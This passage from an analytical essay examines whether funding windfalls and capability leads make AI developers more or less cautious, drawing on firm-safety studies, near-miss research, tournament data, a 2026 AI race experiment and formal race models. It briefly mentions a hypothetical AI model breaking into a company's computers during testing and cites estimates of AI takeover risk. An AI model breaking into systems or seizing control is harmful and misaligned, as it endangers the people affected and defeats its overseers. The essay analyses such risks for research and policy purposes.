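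Cohn and Wardlaw also cite studies of risks to people outside the firm. Airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents, and firms with more debt were more likely to recall products. But passengers and customers can switch to a competitor, so these firms too had something to lose. None of these studies shows that having more money makes a firm spend more to prevent harm that would cost it nothing.

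Debt, Jensen's remedy, can also reduce safety. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, a firm with one standard deviation more debt had 5.6% more injuries the following year. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that when a firm breaks its loan terms and creditors gain influence, their pressure to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous. An older, smaller study found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but it counted inspectors' findings, which can miss cuts that raise injury risk without breaking a rule. Creditors may thus keep an AI developer from wasting money but also lead it to cut back on testing.

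### When the money comes with a boom

Business windfalls often come with a rise in demand, which can reverse their effect on safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes each hour of digging more valuable, so stopping to repair a machine costs more. Overall, price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. When a shock brought a mine cash without making its current output more valuable, injuries fell.

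This is probably the section's most useful result for judging AI developers, because their windfalls seldom come as cash alone. Investors pay most for a developer when customers are eager for its models, which is also when a month's delay costs the most revenue. The evidence from mines suggests that a funding round in a booming market could coincide with hastier releases, even though the money alone would tend to make a developer more cautious. The best test would be a developer that received money while demand for its models was flat.

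### Watching a target or watching survival

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), March and Shapira used interviews and surveys of executives to explain how managers' willingness to take risks changes with their fortunes. The executives thought mostly about how bad an outcome could be and paid little attention to probabilities. They also believed that a firm failing to meet its targets had more reason to take risks than one that was safely meeting them.

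March and Shapira's *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992) models a manager who watches either a target or the level of resources below which the firm would fail. Below the target, the manager takes more risk the larger the shortfall. Above whichever point the manager is watching, the manager takes as much risk as possible while keeping the chance of falling below that point fixed.

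This second rule implies that spare resources lead to larger bets. Suppose a developer has $4 billion more than it needs to survive the year and accepts a 5% chance of losing all of that surplus. If its results follow a bell curve centred on no change, it can accept a standard deviation of about $2.4 billion. Another $4 billion from investors raises this to about $4.9 billion. The developer looks bolder because its bets are twice as large, but its managers are no more willing to risk ruin. Under this rule, harm to outsiders matters only if it could bring the firm down.

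Spare resources and disappointing results can both encourage risk-taking, which makes the model hard to test. Greve (2003) found that Japanese shipbuilders spent more on research when their performance fell short of their aspirations and also when they had more slack, meaning resources beyond what they needed to operate.

A windfall can also raise the target a developer's managers are expected to meet. Investors who pay a high price for the developer's shares expect fast growth, and managers may soon fall short of this new target. They would then have both more money and more reason to take risks.

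Injury records give some support to the idea that earnings targets affect safety. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes research by Caskey and Ozel on listed companies' profits and stock-market analysts' forecasts. Companies that just met or slightly beat the forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers within reach of a forecast probably cut safety spending to meet it. An AI developer that goes public will face these forecasts every quarter, however much cash the flotation raises.

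### When nothing goes wrong

A successful developer usually has money or a lead, and it has usually also made a series of releases without a disaster. That record can affect its judgement even if its appetite for risk stays the same, because people tend to take a lucky escape as proof of safety.

The standard examples are two American space shuttle accidents. Before the *Challenger* accident in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights without destroying the shuttle. Before the *Columbia* accident in 2003, foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and the crews of those flights had all returned safely. NASA's managers came to treat both faults as tolerable, and each fault eventually killed a crew of seven.

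In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people, some of them NASA staff, to assess the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm or wait. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended well were more likely to drive on, though they estimated the danger to be the same as everyone else did.

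An uneventful release usually justifies only slightly more confidence. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a serious accident per release is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, which averages 6%. After one release without an accident, that average should fall only to about 5.8%, and after ten to about 4.4%. It should fall even less if each model is more capable than the last, because earlier releases are then weaker evidence about the next one.

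A developer affected in this way might release a model with a 6% risk because it sincerely believes the risk is below its 3% limit. Tightening the limit would do little good if the developer's estimates were too low, but an outside assessor whose judgment isn't swayed by pride in past successes might correct them.

Later research suggests that the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but more cautious when they saw how nearly it had happened. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern among US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after incidents that gave no clear warning of serious harm. If AI developers learn in the same way, they will respond to a model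 that breaks into a real company's computers but overlook one that tries during a test and fails because the password has changed.

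## Leaders and laggards in contests, from fund managers to a 2026 AI race experiment

Most of the firms in the previous section gained or lost cash, and the researchers paid little attention to where each firm stood among its competitors. A capability lead changes a developer's position relative to its competitors. The standard argument about contests is that whoever is behind should gamble and whoever is ahead should play safe. This follows from arithmetic whenever finishing first is worth far more than finishing second, so it doesn't rely on psychology.

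### Why a laggard wants variance

Suppose two fund managers, Anna and Ben, compete for a single year-end bonus, and halfway through the year Anna leads by 5 percentage points. For the rest of the year, each can either copy the market index, which leaves their score unchanged, or make bets whose results follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Anna's bets are unrelated to Ben's. The table gives Anna's chance of winning.

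| | Ben copies the index | Ben bets |
|---|---|---|
| Anna copies the index | 100% | 69% |
| Anna bets | 69% | 64% |

Ben should bet and Anna should copy the index, regardless of what the other does. The bets earn nothing on average, but Ben is already losing, so falling another 20 points behind costs him nothing, while a lucky run wins him the bonus. Anna is already ahead, so betting could only lose her the bonus.

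Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove this for any two contestants whose results follow a symmetric curve with a single peak. They also show that a third contestant changes the leader's best choice. Anna must then beat both rivals, and if both gamble, at least one of them is quite likely to do well. If her two rivals are tied and both are betting, her chances are as follows.

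| Anna's lead | She copies the index | She bets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 34% | 39% |
| 5 points | 48% | 48% |
| 10 points | 71% | 63% |

Anna's rank gives her a strong reason for caution only when her lead is moderate. With a narrow lead, she should keep gambling like everyone else. With a very large one, her choice hardly matters, since at 30 points ahead she would win about 97% of the time even if she bet. Several AI developers compete closely, so by this argument a developer with a slim lead has little reason to become more careful.

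Chen and colleagues' model also implies that when there are three or more equal contestants, all of them should start by taking as much risk as they can, because whoever gets ahead can play safe later. The prospect of a lead therefore increases risk before anyone has one, even if the eventual leader then takes less.

A leader can also protect its lead by copying a rival's bets, because the two then win or lose together and the gap between them stays the same. An AI developer that rushed out a product to match a competitor's might be protecting its lead this way, and outsiders could easily mistake that for an appetite for risk.

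However, the arithmetic depends on the contest having an end date. Anna can stop betting in July because someone will compare the two scores in December. AI developers have no agreed end date, so a leader that stops taking risks may be overtaken later. A funding round or stock market listing might serve as a temporary end date, since investors compare the companies then.

### Fund managers at mid-year

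Fund managers are a natural test because their pay resembles a prize for finishing near the top. Investors put new money into last year's best funds but mostly leave their existing money in the bad ones, and a fund's fee is a percentage of the money it manages. Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a common type of bonus in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* that pays a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, half a year's for the next quarter, and nothing for the bottom half.

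In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested how fund managers' pay incentives affect the risks they take. They treated each year as a separate contest among 334 growth funds, sorted the funds into mid-year winners and losers, and compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after that point. Losers increased their volatility more than winners did. The difference grew over the years as the industry expanded and investors became more attentive to performance. AI developers' models also appear in widely read rankings, which might similarly strengthen the incentive for developers who are behind to take more risk.

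Later researchers questioned the result. Chen and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Busse, who used daily instead of monthly returns and found no sign that losing funds took more risk, and a 2003 study by Qiu, who found the expected pattern in some years and its reverse in others.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a reason for the confusion. Sorting funds by their mid-year returns also partly sorts them by the risk they had been taking. In a rising market, for example, riskier funds tend to be among the winners. If their risk then falls back towards its usual level, as unusually high readings tend to, the winners seem to have become cautious even though their managers didn't choose to reduce risk. Schwarz corrected for this and still found that mid-year losers increased their risk.

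Chen and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that comparing winners with losers shows that a gap opened between them but not which group changed. They therefore compared both groups with the funds in the middle, using daily returns from 1999 to 2022 and 58,419 yearly records of individual funds. They counted a fund as a leader if it was in the top fifth of its category at the end of June, and as a trailer if it was in the bottom fifth.

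Relative to the middle group, leaders cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points in the second half of the year, and trailers cut theirs by 0.34 points. These changes are small compared with the average fund's volatility of about 20%. Larger leads went with larger cuts, of about 0.63 points of volatility for each extra point of lead. The total effect was still small for most funds, because even a fund near the top of the leading group was only 3.35 points above the cut-off, which implies an extra cut of about 2 points. Leaders also became more cautious as the year went on, as expected if a lead is easier to hold when less time remains.

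The best data support half of the standard argument. Leaders do protect a lead, especially a big one, but laggards do not gamble more. Chen and colleagues say their model did not predict this, and suggest that managers with poor results worry about being fired. The manager March and Shapira describe, who focuses on the risk of ruin instead of on a target, would behave the same way. If the executives of a lagging AI company fear for its survival more than they hope to catch up, they might become more cautious about releases.

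### Weightlifters and the choice of weight

Volatility shows a manager's intentions only indirectly. Weightlifting shows an athlete's intentions more directly, because each athlete must announce a weight before trying to lift it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

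An athlete gets three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and the best successful attempt of each kind counts towards the final score. A heavier weight brings a better score but raises the chance of failure by roughly 1.2 percentage points per extra kilogram, so the weight an athlete announces measures how much risk they choose to take. The average athlete moves across more than six places during a competition, which let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same person on the same day at different ranks. This removes most of the worry that leaders and laggards are different sorts of people.

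Athletes in the lead announced the lightest weights relative to what they could otherwise be expected to attempt. After correcting for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, the researchers found that announced weights rose by about 1.8 kg from first place to sixth, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. They fell again further down the ranking, and beyond seventeenth place they did not differ from the leader's. Athletes took the most risk when they were behind but had a realistic chance of catching up, and took no extra risk when they had almost no chance.

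Two details suggest that the prizes caused this pattern. The sharpest changes between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. Athletes with a close rival ahead and nobody close behind also announced 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides, while those with a close rival behind and nobody close ahead announced 1.2 kg less.

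If AI developers behave like this, one company's windfall will affect its rivals differently. A developer that was level and falls slightly behind would take more risk, especially if nobody is close behind it. One that was already far behind and falls hopelessly behind might take less risk or not react at all. Averaging over all the rivals could hide both effects.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse. At the same announced weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first, and success rates were lower at the more prestigious competitions. Psychological pressure seems the most likely reason, since controlling for tiredness hardly changed the result. A leading AI developer could likewise choose a cautious release but carry it out badly under public scrutiny, and observers could mistake the poor execution for a larger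 appetite for risk.

### The rules of the AI race experiment

Fund managers and weightlifters choose how widely their results will vary, whereas people usually think of a dangerous AI race as a choice between safety and speed. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han) reported an experiment that gave people the choice between safety and speed directly.

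The experiment matched participants recruited online in pairs. Each participant played a company racing towards "technological supremacy" and in every round chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. Players could see each other's previous choices and progress.

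The rounds paid small amounts in an experimental currency worth two pence a unit. Each company earned 1 unit if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Playing unsafe therefore earned a company 1.4 units more than playing safe, whatever its rival did. The big prize of 100 units went to the company with the most steps at the end, or was split equally if they tied.

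Unsafe play also raised a player's risk of a setback, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The risk equalled the cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. With a cap of 60%, someone who played unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only players who won or tied could suffer one.

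The following table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

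With the 10% cap, playing unsafe yields a higher payoff whether the rival plays safe or unsafe. With the 60% cap, each player does best by matching the other, so neither has a reason to switch when both play safe or both play unsafe.

An unsafe choice in this game always moves a player forward, whereas Ben's bets could have pushed him further back. The variance argument therefore cannot explain why a leader would play safe and give up that progress. The leader's reason has to come from the risk of a setback.

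### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and people's general taste for risk to predict how often they played unsafe. They measured that taste by having each participant choose one of six gambles before the race.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56.4% of the time under the 90% cap and 55.8% under the 60% cap. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play in any analysis.

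The researchers added the group with the 10% cap after seeing the early results. Its members played unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than each of the other groups, and each difference was barely statistically significant. But the added group also played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. I think the effect of the lower cap is plausible but unproven.

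The paper's main claims come from analyses the researchers chose after the registered predictions had failed. Such exploratory results can suggest what to test next, but they are weaker evidence, because researchers who look at many patterns will find some by chance. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round on.

The strongest pattern in this analysis was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice (the chance of playing unsafe divided by the chance of playing safe) were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. The effect was statistically significant in every version of the main analysis that included the rival's last move, but narrowly missed significance in a separate preregistered regression meant mainly to test the taste for risk. For the question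 of windfalls, the pattern matters mainly as a way for one company's risk-taking to spread to another, whichever is ahead.

### A closer look at position

According to the paper's summary, being ahead reduced unsafe play and falling behind increased it. The regression supports a narrower claim, because in its fullest version the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The coefficient the researchers emphasise, −0.296 for each step ahead, applies only when both had just played safe. In that case, each step ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (odds ratio 0.74). The p-value was 0.048, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

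That version controls for whether the player chose unsafe in the opening round. Without this control, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 (odds ratio 0.79) and is not significant (p = 0.113). The preregistered regression gave −0.286 (p = 0.064). The three estimates are similar in size, but the evidence that any of them differs from zero is weak.

The regression adds 0.466 to the effect of each step if the player had just played unsafe. The results below are the sums of the terms that apply in each case.

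| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Coefficient per step ahead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

For a player equally likely to play safe or unsafe in a level race, a one-step lead lowers the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 43% after a round in which both played safe. After a round in which only this player was unsafe, the same lead raises it to about 54%. The paper's main text does not test whether this second effect, the sum of −0.296 and 0.466, differs from zero. But it reports that the difference between the two effects, 0.466, is significant, so the effect of a lead seems to depend on how the player has just behaved.

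People played unsafe more often than safe, so cases where a lead went with more unsafe play were common. In simpler regressions that assume position has the same effect on everyone, the coefficient is slightly positive (0.106 or 0.065) but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. On average, then, leaders were not less likely to play unsafe. The regressions fit one straight line through leads and deficits together, so they don't estimate the effect of being behind separately. The "fear of falling behind" that the researchers describe is an interpretation of the same coefficient.

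### Why the leads are hard to interpret

The players earned their leads through their own choices. Each safe choice moves a player one step and each unsafe choice 1.5, so a player can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the rival. A one-step lead means exactly two more unsafe choices. Position in this game therefore reflects past risk-taking, and winners had played unsafe more often than losers.

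This probably makes leaders look less cautious than a lead alone would make them, because people who like unsafe play get ahead and then continue it, which pushes the measured effect of a lead upwards. Controlling for the opening choice removes some of this distortion, and the negative coefficient becomes more negative when the researchers include it. The distortion may be hiding a real tendency for leads to make people careful, so the weak result is not good evidence against that tendency either. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

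The setback rule creates a second difficulty, which works in the opposite direction. A player under the 60% cap who is certain to win a ten-round race has about 110 units at stake. For that player, one more unsafe choice earns 1.4 units but adds 6 percentage points to the risk of losing everything, an expected loss of about 6.6 units. A player who is certain to lose earns the same 1.4 units and risks nothing, because setbacks never affect losers. Sensible players would therefore take more risks when behind than when ahead, even if they didn't care about rank.

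Under the 90% cap, a player can even earn more by staying behind. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who plays safe once and unsafe thereafter stays half a step behind and loses the prize, but collects about 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start.

The group with the 10% cap could help separate the effect of the setback rule from a fear of losing. In that group, a player who is sure to win gains 1.4 units from an extra unsafe choice and loses only about 1.1, so the rule gives a leader no reason to hold back. If leaders there were still more careful than laggards, something other than the rule would have to explain it. The main regression doesn't show whether they were, because it estimates the effect of position for all three groups together.

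The experiment makes unsafe play less risky for laggards than it would be in practice, where accidents also hurt companies that are behind. A lagging developer's model can help a criminal as easily as the leader's can, and the developer may then face lawsuits. The experiment also omits outsiders, so participants never had to weigh a prize against harm to someone else.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a mathematical model of competition between players who always play safe, players who always play unsafe, and players who copy their rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces how often each group played unsafe. But none of these strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model's fit cannot support the claim about falling behind. The model also fits best when the players choose nearly at random.

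Of the studies in this section, the weightlifting study provides the most convincing evidence on the effect of position, because it follows the same people as their rank rises and falls. The experiment is closest to AI in subject but provides weaker evidence on the effect of a lead. It would be much more informative with a modest change to the rules, so that a coin toss gave one player a two-step head start and setbacks could strike anyone who had played unsafe, whether or not they won. The lead would then be a windfall, and any difference in caution between the two players would be an effect of having it. Equilibrium models of AI races make the same comparison in theory, by changing the size of a lead while holding everything else fixed.

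## What race models say a lead does to safety, 2013 to 2026

Most race models look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no developer would gain by abandoning alone.

### A lead in the 2013 model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a report, and a journal published it in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

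Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The number e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Overtaking is then worth just under s − D to it, because that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. So overtaking pays when

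s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is s = D/e, or s = 1 if its lead D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The derivation assumes that the leader chooses first and the second team responds. If both choose at once, less safe outcomes can also be equilibria, because a second team that expects to lose may pick a very low safety level, which stops the leader from raising its own.

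With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a disaster risk of 0.6. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 0.2. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes no risk.

The leader's appetite for risk is the same in all three cases. It always prefers more safety, and a larger lead lets it have more without losing the race. The second team never reduces its safety to overtake, because the leader reduces its own in response to the possibility.

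### Who receives the windfall

The formula depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so the effect of a windfall depends on which team receives it. Suppose teams A, B and C have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and e is again 0.5.

| Windfall | Gap between the top two | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 60% |
| A gains 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| B gains 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| B gains 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
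| C gains 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |

In this model, a windfall is most dangerous when it lets the second team catch up with the first. New funding affects safety only if it changes the gap between the top two teams.

### When positions are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. They assumed each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability affects the result of the race more than skimping on safety does.

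If teams know their own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Its actual lead doesn't affect this choice. A strong team is careful because it is probably ahead, so a capability windfall makes it more careful even if its rival has secretly gained just as much.

If teams don't know their rivals' capability or their own, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), again capped at 1. A developer could plausibly be unsure of its own capability, since it may know how many chips it has but not how hard the remaining problems are. The table below applies the formulas to two teams.

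| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because no team discovers that it is weak or in a close race. Letting teams know only their own capability can be safer or riskier than letting them know every team's, depending on the model's other parameters.

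In *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. On balance, revealing every state's capabilities lowers the risk compared with letting each state know only its own, except in races where a small advantage almost decides the winner. An AI developer's announcement of a new model might therefore reduce competition if the model is much stronger than its rivals' models, but make the race more dangerous if it is only slightly stronger.

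### Laggards that hold back and laggards that gamble

A laggard does not always try to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which competitors who learn that they are far behind give up on the prize. Weightlifters far down the ranking behaved similarly.

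In the 2013 model, hostility can overcome this restraint. Suppose a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6. Overtaking is then worth about 0.4 to the second team. Staying behind is worth 0.45 at an enmity of 0.25, so the team stays put, but only 0.3 at an enmity of 0.5, so it gambles on overtaking. Two teams equally far behind can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same rival's windfall.

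### A leader that lets its rival catch up

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at top speed. There is no danger while both firms' models are below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) may grow with the distance above the threshold.

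The firms' behaviour depends on three numbers. The threshold rises at speed g, where a firm's top speed is 1. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. Fudenberg and Koh compare these numbers with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would hurt a firm as much as the changing hazard it would face if it raced from the threshold. In the table, "pacing" means the firms advance together at the speed of the threshold.

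| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

These results apply to firms that respond only to the current position, not to the history of the race. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

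In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. If the threshold is close, the leader pauses or moves along with the threshold until its rival catches up, although it may race a little further first. After that, both firms keep to the threshold. The leader gives up its lead because it expects its rival to hold back after catching up. If it expects the rival to race forever, it earns more by racing than by slowing down. In one example in the paper, racing earns the leader 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, while slowing down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396.

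The model's formulas imply that a larger lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, the reverse of the 2013 result. In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and the leader exactly on the threshold, racing forever is worth 0.345. Slowing down until the rival catches up, then pacing with it, is worth 0.370 if the lead is 0.1 but 0.337 if the lead is 0.5. The leader is willing to slow down only if its lead is below about 0.29, where 1 is the distance a firm covers at top speed in one unit of time. A larger lead takes the rival longer to close, so the leader loses more growth before the two start pacing together. With a constant hazard above the upper boundary, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

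A sudden gain in capability also moves the leader further above the threshold. Its existing model stays dangerous during a pause, and if safety research is very far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it never stops racing. A capability windfall can therefore push this leader towards racing both by enlarging the lead it would give up by pausing and by lengthening the wait for safety research to catch up.

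Money may have a different effect. Firms can sustain pacing more easily when they care more about future profits, provided the hazard grows as they move further above the threshold. A developer with several years' cash can probably be more patient than one that must raise money next spring, so a funding round might favour restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider AI models that a firm keeps secret until release. In the middle region, pacing then survives only if the delay before a rival learns of a new model is short. Otherwise, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help by shortening this delay.

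### Why three identical labs race so fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the harm from racing. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its model more capable. The share for safety stays at 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

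| | Research share of computing power | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the three labs' combined payoff, leaving out any losses to the public. Racing labs go faster than they would under this rule, partly because arriving early makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy what the other two labs own.

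The contest's share of the difference in risk depends on which force Gan removes first. The share is 91% if Gan removes the contest first and 39% if Gan removes it second, an average of 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the shares are 69% and 20%, and the average is 44%.

One lab acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound every lab.

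Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow the labs if they raced at the assumed speed, but it isn't evidence that they would race that fast. The contest's large share of the gap is also partly built in, because its strength was set to account for whatever racing the other forces don't produce.

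All three labs are identical, so the model doesn't show how a leader would behave, but it does suggest how money affects a race. It starts by assuming that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value and that the labs keep the rest whoever wins. If the part they keep were three times as large, the prize would be a quarter of the total. Racing labs would then devote about 8% of their computing power to research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If the prize instead grew to three-quarters of the total, they would use 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%. In this model, then, wealth that labs keep whoever wins slows the race, and a bigger prize speeds it up. A high share price could have either effect, depending on whether it would survive a rival's victory.

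Gan also shows that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if each immediately published every finding about capability. They would then always be level, and no lab could get ahead, even by cutting safety. In the 2013 model, level teams can still get ahead that way, so they take no precautions at all.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is several months ahead can stop, use the time to test and repair its model, and still release first. People who worry about AI risk often call this "spending a lead on safety", and in 2026 Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend partly on having a significant lead. The 2013 model contains a simple version of the idea, in which the leader can take more precautions than its lead alone would allow because the second team takes precautions too. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2.

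It is very uncertain how much a lead of a few months would improve safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would still be perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead. His overall estimate was about 40%, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of a three-month lead, because the overall estimate covers many situations besides a race in which Anthropic has no lead. He thought that a lead of two or three years, used well, would make the risk substantially lower, but he gave no figure and did not expect such a lead to arise.

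Gan's calculations give a rough comparison, although they are for all three labs slowing down together. The table shows the total delay relative to the 18-month race.

| Delay shared by all three labs | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 4 months | 66% |
| 12 months | 47% |
| 51 months | 6% |

On these assumptions, a delay of a few months reduces the danger but leaves most of it. Leads between AI developers usually last months, so even a leader that used its whole lead for safety work might release a very dangerous model.

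A lead can also be worth less than it seems. Greenblatt notes that AI companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model, and that a thief would gain most of the lead. He also considers a country with much more computing power than its rival. That country could use as much as its rival does on capability and put the rest into safety. But once AI does most AI research, progress may be so fast that cutting the computing power for capability work to a fifth or a tenth gains little time.

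### Pledging the profits in advance

Another way to make a leader safer is to reduce what the second team loses by staying behind. In 2020, O'Keefe and others proposed a Windfall Clause, in which developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. The "windfall" here is the profit at the end of the race, so an ordinary funding round would not trigger the promise.

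*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge that the winner will give a share τ of its prize to good causes. Donation enmity (d) measures how much less a team values those gifts than keeping the prize. A team with d = 0 values them equally, while a team with d = 1 considers the gifts as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies the teams' enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Losing becomes less painful, so the second team is less tempted to overtake and the leader can take more safety precautions.

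When enmity (e) is 0.5, d is 0.4 and the lead is 0.2, a pledge of half the prize reduces enmity to about 0.31 and raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.64. A larger pledge removes the risk entirely. The leader can still gain overall, because it gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to receive one.

| Lead | Smallest pledge that gives full safety | Leader's expected value without the pledge | With it |
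|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 or more | None needed | 1.00 | Less than 1.00 with any pledge |

A capability windfall therefore weakens a leader's reason to sign, because once its lead is large enough for full safety, signing would give money away without making it any safer.

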